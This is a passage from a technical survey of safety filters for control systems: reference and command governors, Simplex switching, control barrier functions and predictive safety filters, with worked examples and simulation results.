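The governor can always keep the target $v$ where it is, so showing that $v$ reaches the request $r$ takes a separate argument. Garone and Kolmanovsky give one for the related command governor, assuming that $r$ is constant and satisfies the margin. The target never moves away from $r$, and its distance to $r$ cannot keep shrinking by large amounts, so the changes in $v$ must shrink to zero. The loop then settles close to its steady state for the current $v$. The margin leaves some slack there, so every target within some fixed distance of $v$ is admissible, and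 the governor can move at least that far towards $r$. Since it can repeat this, $v$ reaches $r$ after a finite number of steps.

Garone and colleagues report the same property for the scalar governor. If the request breaks a limit, the target stops in finite time at the last admissible point on the line towards the request. The argument would fail without the margin, because a loop resting exactly on a limit might have no slack.

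### A simulated mass with three limits

The survey's own example is a double integrator, a mass that a force pushes along a line without friction. With a time step of 0.1 seconds,

$$x_1(t+1)=x_1(t)+0.1x_2(t),\qquad x_2(t+1)=x_2(t)+0.1u(t),$$

where $x_1$ is position and $x_2$ speed. The controller is $u=0.9170(v-x_1)-1.6821x_2$. Position must stay between $-1$ and $1$, and speed and force between $-0.1$ and $0.1$. The mass starts at rest at 0 and the request is 0.5.

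The survey *Reference and Command Governors* (Kolmanovsky, Garone and Di Cairano, 2014) uses a nearly identical controller. Without a governor, speed peaks at about 0.2 and force at about 0.46, two and nearly five times their limits. The governor, whose admissible set consists of 36 inequalities, enforces every limit and brings the target to 0.5 in finite time. At the first step, the force limit alone restricts the target to $0.1/0.9170$, or about 0.109. In the survey's plots, the limited quantities then run along their limits, which a plain low-pass filter can rarely achieve.

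The governor does not change small requests that would not violate a limit. Making the controller gentler could also avoid the violations, but it would slow the response to these small requests.

In *Protecting Systems from Violating Constraints Using Reference Governors*, Kolmanovsky and Li simulated a harder case, a spacecraft with a flexible appendage turning about one axis. They deliberately used an aggressive controller, which would command a torque of about 7.6 for a one-radian turn, against a limit of 0.5. Their governor turned the steps in the requested angle into ramps, and the torque and the bending of the appendage stayed within their limits.

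### More freedom for more computation

A machine often has several targets at once, and the scalar governor applies the same $\kappa$ to all of them. Take a robot arm with two joints that should both move from 0 to 1, where a limit stops the first joint at 0.5. The scalar governor halts at (0.5, 0.5), although nothing prevents the second joint from reaching 1. Researchers have developed several governors with more freedom:

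| Governor | What it chooses at each step | How it computes the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar | One $\kappa$ for all targets | A formula |
| Vector | A separate $\kappa$ for each target | A small quadratic programme |
| Command | The targets themselves | A small quadratic programme |
| Extended command | The targets and a temporary correction | A larger quadratic programme |

The command governor solves a quadratic programme, which is an optimisation problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints. It minimises the weighted squared distance $\|v-r\|_Q^2$ over all admissible targets $v$, so it would send the arm to (0.5, 1). The programme has only one unknown for each component of $v$, but often a great many inequalities. Engineers can solve it in advance for all states and requests and store the result as a table of linear formulas, but the table can grow large, and they must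 recompute it whenever the model or a limit changes.

The extended command governor plans a reference that changes over time. It adds to a constant target $\rho$ a correction that dies away, so that the planned reference $k$ steps ahead is

$$\hat v(k)=\rho+C_\chi A_\chi^k\chi.$$

The designer fixes the matrices $C_\chi$ and $A_\chi$, and the governor chooses $\rho$ and the starting value $\chi$. This helps most when a machine is moving so fast that no constant target is safe, but it would be safe to follow a target that first pulls back and then relaxes. Garone and colleagues describe governors that adjust a vehicle's steering angle and brakes to keep it from rolling over. The scalar and the extended governor both prevented rollover, but the extended one could do so from a much larger set of states. In simulation, the extended governor also handled a manoeuvre at 30 metres a second, even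 though its model assumed 22.5.

If a sudden push to the machine makes the last target inadmissible, the scalar governor can only keep that target or move along the line from it to $r$, whereas the command governor searches all targets and will find an admissible one if it exists. Garone and Kolmanovsky caution that this search can make the target jump erratically, which for some machines is worse than briefly holding the old value.

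Their own contribution makes the command governor usable on slow processors. A solver that runs out of time may return a poor answer, so they accept a proposed target $v'$ only if it is admissible and satisfies

$$\|v'-r\|_Q^2\ \le\ \|v(t-1)-r\|_Q^2-\|v'-v(t-1)\|_Q^2.$$

Otherwise the governor holds the last target. With equal weights, the inequality confines $v'$ to the ball whose diameter is the line segment from the last target to the request, so any accepted move brings the target closer to the request. Safety and finite-time arrival still hold if the solver finds at least some minimum improvement whenever the loop has nearly settled.

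The rule also works with a simplified admissible set that omits nearly redundant inequalities. Such a set may not be invariant, so the last target can drop out of it. Holding that target is still safe, because the simplified set lies inside $O_\infty$ and the original prediction covers the whole future. According to the survey, this simplification can cut a scalar governor's computation tenfold, but it slows the response somewhat.

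### Loops that are not linear

The simplest approach to a nonlinear loop is to design the governor for a linear approximation and correct its predictions by the latest observed error. Engineers used this method on a fuel cell, where a sudden demand for current can starve the cell of oxygen. The governor updated every 10 milliseconds, and each update took 1.3 milliseconds on a production car microcontroller. It used 4 kilobytes of memory. But the correction assumes that the error stays constant over the prediction horizon, so recursive feasibility is no longer guaranteed.

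A second approach simulates the nonlinear model directly. The governor first tries $\kappa=1$, simulates the loop for $k^*$ steps with that target held constant, and checks every limit as well as the steady output. If a check fails, it tries $\kappa=0.5$, and then keeps halving the interval between the largest value that passed and the smallest that failed. Ten rounds find $\kappa$ to within about a thousandth, provided that smaller values always pass when a larger one does. This restores the guarantee but requires many simulations per step. Ossareh and colleagues found that running them in parallel on a graphics card doesn't help much for this basic version, but was up to a thousand times faster than using a single processor core when the governor also had to test thousands of possible disturbances.

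A Lyapunov function avoids the simulations. As in the previous section, $V(x,v)$ never increases while the target stays constant, so the loop cannot leave a region $V(x,v)\le\Gamma(v)$ around its steady state $\bar x_v$. The engineer chooses $\Gamma(v)$ as the largest value for which this region fits inside the limits. For a single limit $c^Tx\le d$ and the quadratic function $V=(x-\bar x_v)^TP(x-\bar x_v)$, it has a formula:

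$$\Gamma(v)=\frac{(d-c^T\bar x_v)^2}{c^TP^{-1}c}.$$

The governor may then move the target as long as the current state is inside the new target's region. This condition is quick to check but conservative, since the region is usually smaller than the full set of admissible states.

The explicit reference governor does not even search for $\kappa$. It moves the target continuously towards the request, at a speed proportional to the remaining margin:

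$$\dot v=K\,\big[\Gamma(v)-V(x,v)\big]\,\frac{r-v}{\max\{\|r-v\|,\varepsilon\}}.$$

When the state reaches the edge of its region, the bracket is zero and the target stops. In a continuous version of the platform with $\dot x=0.5(v-x)$ and a speed limit of 0.1, $V=(v-x)^2$ and $\Gamma=0.04$. While the request is still far away, the platform settles at a speed of 0.035 with $K=1$ and 0.088 with $K=10$. A larger $K$ brings the speed closer to the limit, but a digital computer updates $v$ in steps, and too large a $K$ would carry the target past the margin between two updates. *Explicit Reference Governor for Continuous Time Nonlinear Systems Subject to Convex Constraints* (2014), which introduced the method, describes it as needing little computation but not optimal.

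The target can also get stuck near an obstacle. Designers usually add terms that push it away from the obstacle and tune them by hand. Nakano, Garone and Notomista (2026), in *Optimization-Free Constrained Control with Guaranteed Recursive Feasibility*, replace the tuning with a formula that sets the target's velocity to the permitted value closest to the desired one. A velocity of zero is always permitted, for the same reason that $\kappa=0$ is. They prove that the target reaches the request if the request lies inside the set of safe steady targets and that set is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. If an obstacle makes the set non-convex, their theorem guarantees safety, but the target may stop before it reaches the request.

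Researchers commonly assume that the limits are convex. A scalar governor moves the reference along a straight line, so it stops in front of any obstacle on that line. If it is given a curve of admissible targets around the obstacle, it can follow that curve instead. *Dynamically Feasible Planning and Control in Complex Environments* (2026) extends governors for linear systems to limits that consist of several convex regions joined together.

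### A stable loop and a model of it

The guarantees so far assume a stable loop and a model that predicts its response. If the loop is unstable, holding the target constant is not a safe fallback, because the state can drift away from any steady value.

A governor can work even if the loop is stable only near each steady state. Kolmanovsky and Li give the example $\dot x_1=x_1^2+u$, with a conventional controller and an actuator limited to $\pm20$. The controller holds the system at any target between $-4$ and $2.56$. But if the system starts at $-4$ and receives the target $2.56$ at once, the actuator saturates and the response becomes unstable. A governor that moved the target in stages kept the loop stable and the overshoot below its limit. To build the governor's safe set, they simulated many combinations of target and state for 30 seconds each and fitted four simple shapes inside the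 region where the simulations succeeded. Because the set is inferred from samples, there is no proof that every point in it is safe. A simple filter with a time constant of half a second also prevented the instability, but it slowed the response unnecessarily.

An error in the model can also stop the governor from updating the target. If the machine drifts into a state from which the model predicts a violation for every target on the line, the scalar governor keeps the last one. Garone and colleagues call this "hang up" when it persists. A brief pause may be acceptable, but a long one is a problem because the machine does not respond to its operator. The standard protection is to compute the admissible set with an allowance for bounded disturbances, which makes the set smaller.

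Another gap is that the theory treats $r$ as given. An operator or planner who watches the machine and adjusts the request closes a second feedback loop around the governor. The limits still hold, since the governor checks every target whatever its source, but the survey listed whether the outer loop settles as a largely open question in 2016.

### Learning the model during operation

Oveissi and Goel designed a governor for machines that have no prior model. At every step, an adaptive controller fits a linear model to the latest measurements and uses it to recompute its gains. The governor uses the same model to predict whether a target is safe.

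This removes the basis of recursive feasibility. The last target was admissible under the old model, but the new model may predict that this target breaks a limit, in which case $\kappa=0$ is no longer a safe choice. Every other point on the line to the request may fail too. Their governor therefore drops $\kappa$ and searches an interval of targets, including those further from the request than the last one. It tries 21 values, simulates 200 steps for each, and repeats the search twice on a finer grid around the best value. If no target satisfies all the limits, it takes the one with the smallest sum of squared predicted violations, with a slight preference for targets near the request.

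Oveissi and Goel tested the governor in three simulations: a linear system with two state variables, an oscillator, and a fluid-flow equation with 100 state variables, seven of which the controller measured. The limited output stayed within its bound in all three. In the oscillator and the flow, the governor at times found no admissible target, and the only protection then was its least-bad choice. Oveissi and Goel state that they have not established recursive feasibility, constraint satisfaction or stability. The simulations show that the idea can work, which is much weaker than the guarantee of a classical governor.

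The learning reference governor that Kolmanovsky and Li describe gives up less. It applies small changes in the target to the real machine and records how far the output strays from its steady value before settling. It also needs, in advance, an upper bound on how quickly that deviation can grow as the target and starting state vary. From this bound and each experiment, the governor calculates the largest deviation that similar changes could cause, and it permits a change only if that deviation is within the distance to the limit. It therefore breaks no limit even while learning, and it becomes less cautious as data accumulate. The guarantee depends on the assumed bound being correct, which somebody has to justify for a complicated machine. The published tests of this version, such as preventing a truck from rolling over, are simulations.

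### Origins, and the alternative of model predictive control

Petros Kapasouris, Michael Athans and Gunter Stein proposed the first such schemes in the late 1980s, in continuous time, for aircraft whose control surfaces reach the end of their travel. An unstable fighter can go out of control if a large pilot command pushes its control surfaces to that limit. In 1991 Elmer Gilbert and Kok Tin Tan published the theory of maximal output admissible sets, which made a discrete-time version practical. The early "static" governor scaled the request, $v=\kappa r$, and could oscillate, so researchers replaced it with the rule that starts from the last target. Command governors and governors for nonlinear systems followed in the late 1990s.

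The main alternative is model predictive control. At every step, it computes a sequence of future inputs that minimises an objective function within the limits, applies the first input and starts again. It replaces the existing controller, whereas a governor is added to it. Because it chooses the actuator commands directly, it can use braking or steering in ways that the original controller never would. A governor can only choose among the responses that the existing loop produces, so it cannot correct a poorly designed loop.

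In return, the governor has far less to compute than a model predictive controller, and when no limit is near, the loop behaves exactly as it did when its designers tested it. Garone and colleagues regard the two methods as closely related. A governor is in effect a predictive controller that plans a single move, checks the limits over an unlimited future and adjusts the reference. With one particular choice of its matrices, the extended command governor is a form of model predictive control.

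Engineers also combine governors with predictive controllers. A predictive controller can fail to find a solution after a large jump in the request, and a governor in front of it can break the jump into manageable steps. The governor can also reduce computing time. In *A Computationally Governed Log-domain Interior-point Method for Model Predictive Control*, Leung, Permenter and Kolmanovsky (2022) adjusted the reference so that each solution stayed close to the previous one, which gave the solver a good starting point. This cut the worst-case computing time by 90% in their numerical experiment.

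## Enforcing limits by correcting or replacing the command

A reference governor needs a loop that is already stable. Many learned controllers send commands straight to the actuators, and nobody has proved that the resulting loop is stable, so the filter has to act on the command itself. In every control cycle, it receives the state $x$ and the primary controller's desired input $u_{\text{des}}$ and sends the machine an actual input $u_{\text{act}}$.

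Hsu and colleagues define a perfect filter of this kind. For each state $x$ in the viability kernel, let $U_s(x)$ contain every permitted input that keeps the next state in the kernel. The filter passes $u_{\text{des}}$ if it belongs to $U_s(x)$ and otherwise sends an input that does. Because the kernel is control invariant, $U_s(x)$ is never empty, so the system never leaves the kernel. In principle, separating the task from safety does not reduce performance, since the best task controller behind a perfect filter does as well as the best controller that respects the limits on its own.

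Engineers rarely know the whole kernel, so practical filters use a smaller safe set. These filters differ mainly in how they find an input that keeps the system inside that set.

### Switching to a backup controller

The simplest design is a Simplex switch with an explicit safe set $C_S$, which the engineer has computed in advance and which is forward invariant under a backup controller $u_b$. In the version that Hobbs and colleagues give, each cycle has three steps:

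1. Use the model to predict the next state under $u_{\text{des}}$.
2. If the predicted state lies in $C_S$, send $u_{\text{des}}$.
3. Otherwise, send the backup's command $u_b(x)$.

If the system starts in $C_S$, it stays there whatever the primary controller does. The filter sends $u_{\text{des}}$ only after checking that the next state is in $C_S$. Otherwise it sends $u_b$, and the next state is still in $C_S$ because the backup never takes the system out of that set. The same reasoning applies at every later step.

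Like the other designs, it assumes that the system starts in the set and that the model predicts the next state correctly. A damaged actuator can make that prediction wrong, and *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha) warns that a Simplex design made for the undamaged machine may then fail.

Let $h$ be the function that is non-negative on the safe set. A filter that monitors continuously can switch to the backup when $h(x)\le\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive value. Hobbs and colleagues print this condition as $h(x)\ge\varepsilon$, which is backwards because it would run the backup deep inside the safe set and return control to the primary at the edge. Their condition for the simulated version below has the same error.

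That version replaces the large stored set with the simulation test described earlier. The filter predicts the next state under $u_{\text{des}}$ and passes the command only if, in simulation, the backup brings the system from that state into the backup's invariant region $C_b$ without breaking a limit. Under the backup, the system never leaves the set of states that pass this test, so the same two-case proof applies. The simulation must start from the predicted state, not the present one, because the backup must still be able to keep the system within its limits after the command has taken effect.

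The F-16's automatic ground-collision system works this way. Its backup manoeuvre, a roll to wings level followed by a 5 g pull-up, takes over when its predicted path would come too close to the terrain. The backup can also be an optimiser. In a simulation by Hobbs and colleagues, a 50-kilogram spacecraft with half-newton thrusters had to stay at least half a kilometre from another spacecraft. Every second, a solver searched for a plan that ended on a natural orbit outside the forbidden zone, and a state counted as safe if such a plan existed.

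### Where Simplex came from

Simplex is older than the 2001 paper to which Crenshaw traces it. In *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) wanted to upgrade factory and defence software while it was running, and were not thinking of learned controllers. They describe a plant where researchers had found a better process and proved it on a pilot line, but the line manager refused to install it because the last change to the control code had stopped production.

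Simplex addresses this problem by letting the new software control the machine while a trusted "safety unit" stands by. Majority voting among several computers does not solve it, because the others outvote the new software if only a minority run it, and a bug makes the system fail if a majority do. In one demonstration, Sha and colleagues had a personal computer balance an inverted pendulum and invited the audience to put any bugs they liked into the control program. They report that such changes could improve the pendulum's control but not degrade it. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applied the design to a vapour-deposition process used in making semiconductors.

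*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the principle with sorting programs. Suppose engineers have verified a slow program but not a fast one. They can run the fast one, check in a single pass that its output is in order, and use the slow one if the check fails or the output is late. A command to a machine usually can't be checked for correctness this way, so the filter tests whether the backup could still recover from the resulting state. If it could, the filter allows the command, even though the command may not be correct.

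Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a practical example. Its normal flight controller is complex, and its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747 that had been in service for over 25 years. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within the region where the secondary controller can keep it stable.

### Doing without a trusted backup

A verified backup can be hard to build, especially for a nonlinear machine. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove the need for one by verifying individual plans during operation:

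1. The primary controller proposes a command.
2. An unverified backup planner extends it into a sequence of commands.
3. A trusted decision module checks that the whole sequence keeps the system within its limits, and that repeating the last command forever would too.
4. If the sequence passes, the module stores it in place of the old one. If it fails, or the check takes too long, the module keeps the old one. Either way, it sends the first command of the stored sequence and deletes it from the store, unless it is the only one left.

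The stored plan is always safe from the current state. It is safe at the start by assumption, only another safe plan can replace it, and the rest of a safe plan remains safe after its first command is executed. Both controllers can therefore be wrong at every step without causing a violation. This proof would also hold for a module that rejected every plan, so Mehmood and colleagues add a second theorem. The primary stays in control throughout if every command it issues leaves some safe continuation, the planner always finds one, and the module accepts every safe plan.

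The test simulated F-16s that all flew towards the centre of a circle. The backup planner used neural networks compressed from a collision-avoidance system, which most analyses had examined only for pairs of aircraft. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two pass 175 feet apart, where anything under 500 feet counts as a near collision. When the decision module enforced a minimum separation of 1,500 feet, the closest approach was 1,602 feet with three aircraft and 1,500.5 feet with fifteen, a simulation with 240 state variables.

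The filter was also less intrusive. When four aircraft met, the networks alone kept them at least 5,342 feet apart, while the filtered aircraft came within 1,600 feet and flew much straighter paths.

The simulation used to check plans ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft. A computer handling fifteen aircraft one after another could therefore simulate only about seven seconds of flight for each in the two seconds between decisions. A check that ran out of time would not endanger the aircraft, but they would keep following the old plan.

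The proof also depends on a correct test of what happens after the plan ends. For the aircraft, the module requires nearly level wings and growing distances between all pairs for several seconds. If the aircraft then fly straight at constant speed, those distances keep growing. In a second case study, with wheeled robots, the module requires that their straight paths never cross. This is not quite enough, because the robots must stay 1.7 units apart, and a fast robot can pass half a unit behind a nearly stationary one without their paths crossing.

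### Limiting how fast the margin can shrink

A control-barrier-function filter adjusts the command instead of switching controllers. It applies to systems in which the input enters linearly, $\dot x=f(x)+g(x)u$, and it solves

$$u_{\text{act}}=\arg\min_{u\in U}\|u-u_{\text{des}}\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \nabla h(x)\cdot\big(f(x)+g(x)u\big)+\alpha(h(x))\ge 0,$$

where $U$ is the set of permitted inputs and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. The first term of the constraint is the rate at which $h$ changes. Far inside the safe set, $h$ may fall quickly. As $h$ gets smaller, the permitted rate shrinks, and at the boundary $h$ may not fall at all.

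With $\alpha(h)=kh$ for a positive constant $k$, the constraint is $\dot h\ge -kh$, so $h(t)$ is at least $h(0)e^{-kt}$ and can approach zero but never cross it. For other choices of $\alpha$, the constraint at the boundary is Nagumo's condition, which keeps the system in the set.

The filter also needs every state in the set to have at least one permitted input that satisfies the constraint. Hobbs and colleagues note that a suitable $\alpha$ exists whenever the set is control invariant. The constraint is linear in $u$ and the objective is quadratic, so the filter solves a quadratic programme with one unknown per actuator.

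Engineers cannot simply use the original limit as $h$, because the input does not directly affect how fast the distance to the wall changes. The constraint would contain no $u$, so the filter would have nothing to adjust. Engineers can instead compute a proper safe set, whose function $h$ also depends on speed, or use high-order barrier functions, which also constrain how quickly the rate of change itself can vary. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019), an overview of the theory, cites work on such functions and applications to fixed-wing aircraft and groups of robots.

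A barrier filter can also use a simulated backup. It then applies the constraint to the points along the simulated path, which requires calculating how each point would move if the present state changed slightly. For a machine with 13 state variables, the computer integrates 169 equations in addition to the original 13. The backup must also be smooth, so engineers replace a hard cut-off at the actuator's limit with a rounded curve.

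### Planning an escape at every step

The predictive safety filter searches for an escape instead of simulating a fixed one. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, have it plan $N$ inputs $u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}$ at each step by solving

$$\min\ \|u_{\text{des}}-u_0\|\quad\text{subject to}\quad x_{i+1}=f(x_i,u_i),\quad x_i\in C_A,\quad u_i\in U,\quad x_N\in S_t,$$

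where $x_0$ is the present state, $C_A$ the constraint set and $S_t$ a terminal set from which a known controller can keep the system within its limits forever. Only the first input has to resemble the primary controller's command. The rest of the plan shows that an escape exists.

If the problem has a solution, the filter sends $u_0$ and plans again at the next step. If not, the filter solves it with a plan of $N-1$ steps, then $N-2$, and so on, returning to the full length as soon as it can. If the length reaches zero, the system is in $S_t$ and the known controller takes over.

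A shorter plan always exists, because after the system carries out the first input of a valid plan, the remaining inputs still lead from the new state to $S_t$ within the limits. A full-length plan may not exist, because the known controller can take the system out of $S_t$ for a while, although never beyond the limits. In many predictive controllers, $S_t$ is itself invariant, so any valid plan can continue for one more step inside $S_t$, and the full-length problem always has a solution.

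Wabersich and Zeilinger simulated a learner that had to swing a pendulum from hanging (0 degrees) to upright (180 degrees) without passing 185 degrees. The filter planned 20 steps ahead and ran in real time. Its terminal set was a region around the hanging position where the motor can be off. The learner succeeded after eight attempts, or 30 seconds of motion, without breaking a limit. The same learning policy broke limits when it ran without the filter. The filter built its model partly from data gathered during learning, and intervened less as the model improved. *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (2026) continues this work with neural-network models.

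### Shields for systems with finitely many states

When a system has a finite number of states and actions, such as a robot vacuum cleaner on a floor plan of square cells, the set recursion described earlier always finishes, because every pass either removes a state or ends the calculation. The result is a table of allowed actions for each state, and a shield checks each proposed action against it. For example, if the cleaner slides one cell after braking, the table excludes entering the cell next to the stairs at full speed. Every allowed action leads to a state that has an allowed action of its own, so a shielded system that starts in the table stays in it. To enforce a rule about the order of events, engineers add a state variable that records which events have already happened. The table grows with the number of variables as quickly as a reachability grid does.

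### Early and late braking at the wall

Suppose the car is one unit from the wall and approaching at speed 1, so $x=(-1,1)$, and the primary controller demands full acceleration, $u_{\text{des}}=1$. The function for an approaching car is $h=-2x_1-x_2^2$, which equals 1 here. With $\alpha(h)=h$, the barrier constraint is

$$-2x_2(1+u)+h\ge 0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad -2(1+u)+1\ge 0\qquad\text{and}\qquad u\le-0.5.$$

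The barrier filter therefore brakes at half force. A Simplex switch that looks 0.1 seconds ahead predicts the state $(-0.895,\,1.1)$, where $h$ is 0.58. That state is in the safe set, so the switch lets the full acceleration through. If both filters update every 0.1 seconds, they continue as follows:

| Time (s) | $h$ with Simplex | Simplex command | $h$ with barrier filter | Barrier command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
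| 0 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 | −0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.58 | 1 | 0.90 | −0.53 |
| 0.2 | 0.12 | −1 | 0.81 | −0.55 |
| 0.3 | 0.12 | −1 | 0.74 | −0.56 |

Both cars stay safe. Under Simplex the car reaches speed 1.2 and then has to brake at full force. Under the barrier filter it slows down from the start and never brakes harder than about 0.6. A predictive filter with a long enough plan would also allow two steps of full acceleration. It would then brake at 0.49, just enough to reach the edge of the safe set, and brake at full force after that.

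The engineer can make the barrier filter act later by choosing a steeper $\alpha$. With $\alpha(h)=4h$, the bound at $(-1,1)$ is $u\le 1$, so the filter does not intervene. But the proof assumes that the constraint holds at every instant, and a computer enforces it only at each update. With $\alpha(h)=20h$, the car accelerates fully for two steps from the same state and arrives at $(-0.78,\,1.2)$, where the bound is $u\le 0$. After coasting for 0.1 seconds, it has $h=-0.12$ and can no longer stop in time. The Simplex switch avoids this error because it checks the state the car would reach by the next update.

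Hobbs and colleagues compared two Simplex filters and two barrier filters on this car, with one of each type using an explicit safe set and the other a simulated backup. The car started at rest at $x=(-1.75,\,0)$, the primary controller commanded full acceleration throughout, and the filters updated ten times a second. The two Simplex filters behaved almost identically, as did the two barrier filters, so how the safe set was found mattered much less than how the filter intervened. All four let the car use a similar part of the safe set, though the barrier filters were slightly more conservative because of $\alpha$.

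The tutorial does not give the $\alpha$ used. With $\alpha(h)=h$, the barrier filter would start to limit the acceleration after 0.66 seconds, at speed 0.66. The Simplex switch with an explicit set first brakes after 1.3 seconds, at speed 1.3. In the plot for Simplex with a simulated backup, one backup path runs into the wall. That path starts from the state predicted after one more step of acceleration, and the filter blocked that step because the path hits the wall. Hobbs and colleagues suggest adding a buffer, which makes the filter switch a little earlier.

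Operators may want a filter to intervene late. In a 1995 study for the F-16 system, pilots flew towards the ground and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded from the results that an automatic recovery would not be a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. A filter that eased the aircraft away from the ground much earlier would have interfered with low flying.

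### Chatter and latching

A Simplex switch that returns control as soon as the primary's command passes the check can chatter, or switch back and forth rapidly. If the demand for full acceleration continues, the car in the table eventually comes to rest touching the wall. The switch then reverses it slightly, which makes enough room for the primary to drive it forward again. In exact arithmetic, the car alternates forever between 0.2 seconds of full braking and 0.2 seconds of full acceleration, staying within a hundredth of a unit of the wall without breaking the limit.

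A latched switch keeps the backup running until a separate release condition is met. The condition may be that a fixed time has passed, that the machine has reached a particular state, or that a person has returned control. The F-16 system holds its manoeuvre until the aircraft is on a collision-free course. Latching stops the chatter but keeps the primary controller from its task for longer, so a release condition that is too strict can make the machine useless.

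Another remedy is to switch to the backup at one value of $h$ and back to the primary only at a larger one. Engineers can also blend the two commands gradually near the boundary. A barrier filter avoids the problem because its output changes smoothly with the state. For the car in the table, the filter's command approaches zero as the car slowly nears the wall.

Returning control quickly has advantages. In a test of black-box Simplex, twelve robots crossed a circle to the opposite side. The decision module rejected the primary controller's plan ten times and returned control each time a new plan passed. All twelve arrived, and the smallest distance between any two was 1.724 units, above the required minimum of 1.7.

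### When no command satisfies the constraints

An optimisation-based filter can have no solution when a disturbance pushes the system out of the safe set. If the car is at $(-1.75,\,2)$, $h$ is $-0.5$, and with $\alpha(h)=h$ the barrier constraint requires $u\le-1.125$, but the brakes can deliver only $-1$. Hobbs and colleagues recommend keeping a backup controller for this case. Here it would apply full braking, which at least lowers the impact speed.

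Adding a limit can have the same effect. Suppose a rule for passenger comfort forbids braking harder than 0.3. At $(-1,1)$, avoiding the wall requires $u\le-0.5$ and the comfort rule requires $u\ge-0.3$, so no input satisfies both. The engineer computed the safe set assuming full braking, and the set is not control invariant under the comfort rule.

Simplex has a similar problem when several limits each have their own backup, since the switch can run only one at a time. One experimental aircraft system deals with the most urgent danger first, so the aircraft may leave its permitted airspace to avoid hitting the ground. Another picks a manoeuvre that avoids both the ground and other aircraft. Hobbs and colleagues expect the combined approach to choose better manoeuvres but to cost much more to develop.

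Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) warn in *Predictive control barrier functions* that even a minor model error can leave the predictive filter without a solution. They add a second optimisation problem that permits but penalises violations of the limits. This problem always has a solution, and following that solution brings the system back to states where the original filter works, though the system may break a limit during the recovery.

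### Choosing a design

| Design | Needed in advance | Work in each cycle | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex, explicit set | A large invariant set and its backup | Predict one step and check the set | Late and abrupt |
| Simplex, simulated backup | A backup and a small invariant region | Simulate the backup | Late and abrupt |
| Barrier filter, explicit set | A large control invariant set and $\alpha$ | Solve a small quadratic programme | Gradual |
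| Predictive filter | A small terminal set and its controller | Optimise a plan of $N$ steps | Late, with the smallest change to the command |

Simplex with an explicit set needs the least computing during operation and is the easiest to verify, because its logic is a single comparison and engineers can test the backup separately. It suits machines with few state variables, for which engineers can find a large safe set. Simulating the backup extends the design to machines with more state variables, but the safe set is then only as large as the backup allows. The first standard for run time assurance on unmanned aircraft, published by the standards body ASTM, is based on Simplex. A later version also allows other kinds of filter.

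A barrier filter is the better choice where abrupt commands are a problem, if engineers can find a control invariant set. The Robotarium, the remotely programmable robot laboratory mentioned earlier, uses a barrier filter, and finding the set is easy because it plans with a very simple model of its robots' motion. With an explicit set, the filter's proof needs no backup controller, but a practical filter should have one for cases without a solution. Engineers must verify both the set and the solver, and show that the filter updates often enough for the chosen $\alpha$.

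The predictive filter allows the most freedom of movement for a given terminal set. Any path that a fixed backup could take to that set within $N$ steps is also a valid plan, and the optimiser can find others. For the earlier vehicle whose backup only turns left, a planner would also find the turn to the right. However, the filter must solve a nonlinear optimisation problem in every cycle, and the solver may take too long or miss a solution that exists.

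Such an optimiser is hard to verify, but it doesn't have to be part of the trusted base. Mehmood and colleagues used predictive controllers as both primary and backup in their robot tests, and deliberately made them unreliable by stopping the optimisation early. The decision module only had to check the finished plan. For seven robots with 28 state variables, computing every position they could reach under bounded sensor errors or disturbances took about two milliseconds on a laptop.

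## Allowing for model error, disturbances and faulty measurements

Every filter described so far predicts what the machine will do next, and its proof holds only if the prediction is right. In a simulation from *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026), a quadrotor was about 59% heavier than in its model. A filter that used the model's lower mass to simulate the backup manoeuvre intervened too late, and the quadrotor broke its altitude limit.

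Engineers can respond with a more detailed model. Hobbs and colleagues warn that this can become exhausting, and that a complex model sometimes predicts less accurately than the simple one it replaced. The usual alternative is to keep the simple model and add an unknown disturbance $w$, which stands for wind, friction and the model's own errors:

$$\dot x=f(x)+g_1(x)u+g_2(x)w,\qquad w\in W.$$

The engineer only has to specify a set $W$ that contains the disturbance $w$, without predicting its value. A set of states is robustly forward invariant if the system, once inside, stays there for every disturbance in $W$. The guarantee then does not require an exact model, provided that the bound on the error is correct.

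### Tightening the limits

Take the platform from the section on reference governors, whose controller closes half the distance to the target $v$ in each step. Suppose that something also pushes it by up to 0.02 per step, and that its position must stay between $-1$ and $1$:

$$x(t+1)=0.5x(t)+0.5v+w(t),\qquad |w(t)|\le 0.02,\qquad |x(t)|\le 1.$$

The first push can move the platform 0.02 off its predicted path. By the next step the controller has halved that error, but another push can add 0.02, which makes 0.03. The step after that allows 0.035, and the total approaches

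$$0.02\,(1+0.5+0.25+\dots)=0.04.$$

The platform can therefore drift 0.04 beyond $v$, so $v$ may not exceed 0.96. With $v=1$, a steady push would carry it to 1.04.

Garone and colleagues give the general rule for linear loops. Let $\hat Y_k$ contain every deviation that the disturbance could have caused in the output after $k$ steps. The governor makes its usual prediction without the disturbance and compares it with tighter limits:

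$$\hat y(k\,|\,v,x)\in Y\sim\hat Y_k,\qquad\text{where}\qquad Y\sim E=\{y: y+e\in Y\ \text{for every } e\in E\}.$$

The operation $\sim$ is the Pontryagin difference, which keeps only the points of $Y$ that remain in $Y$ after any deviation in $E$. For the platform, it shrinks the permitted range to $\pm0.98$ after one step, $\pm0.97$ after two, and eventually $\pm0.96$.

Engineers can compute these tighter limits in advance, so the governor needs no extra computation during operation. The governor also remains recursively feasible. The last target is still admissible whatever the last disturbance was, because the tightened limits already allowed for it.

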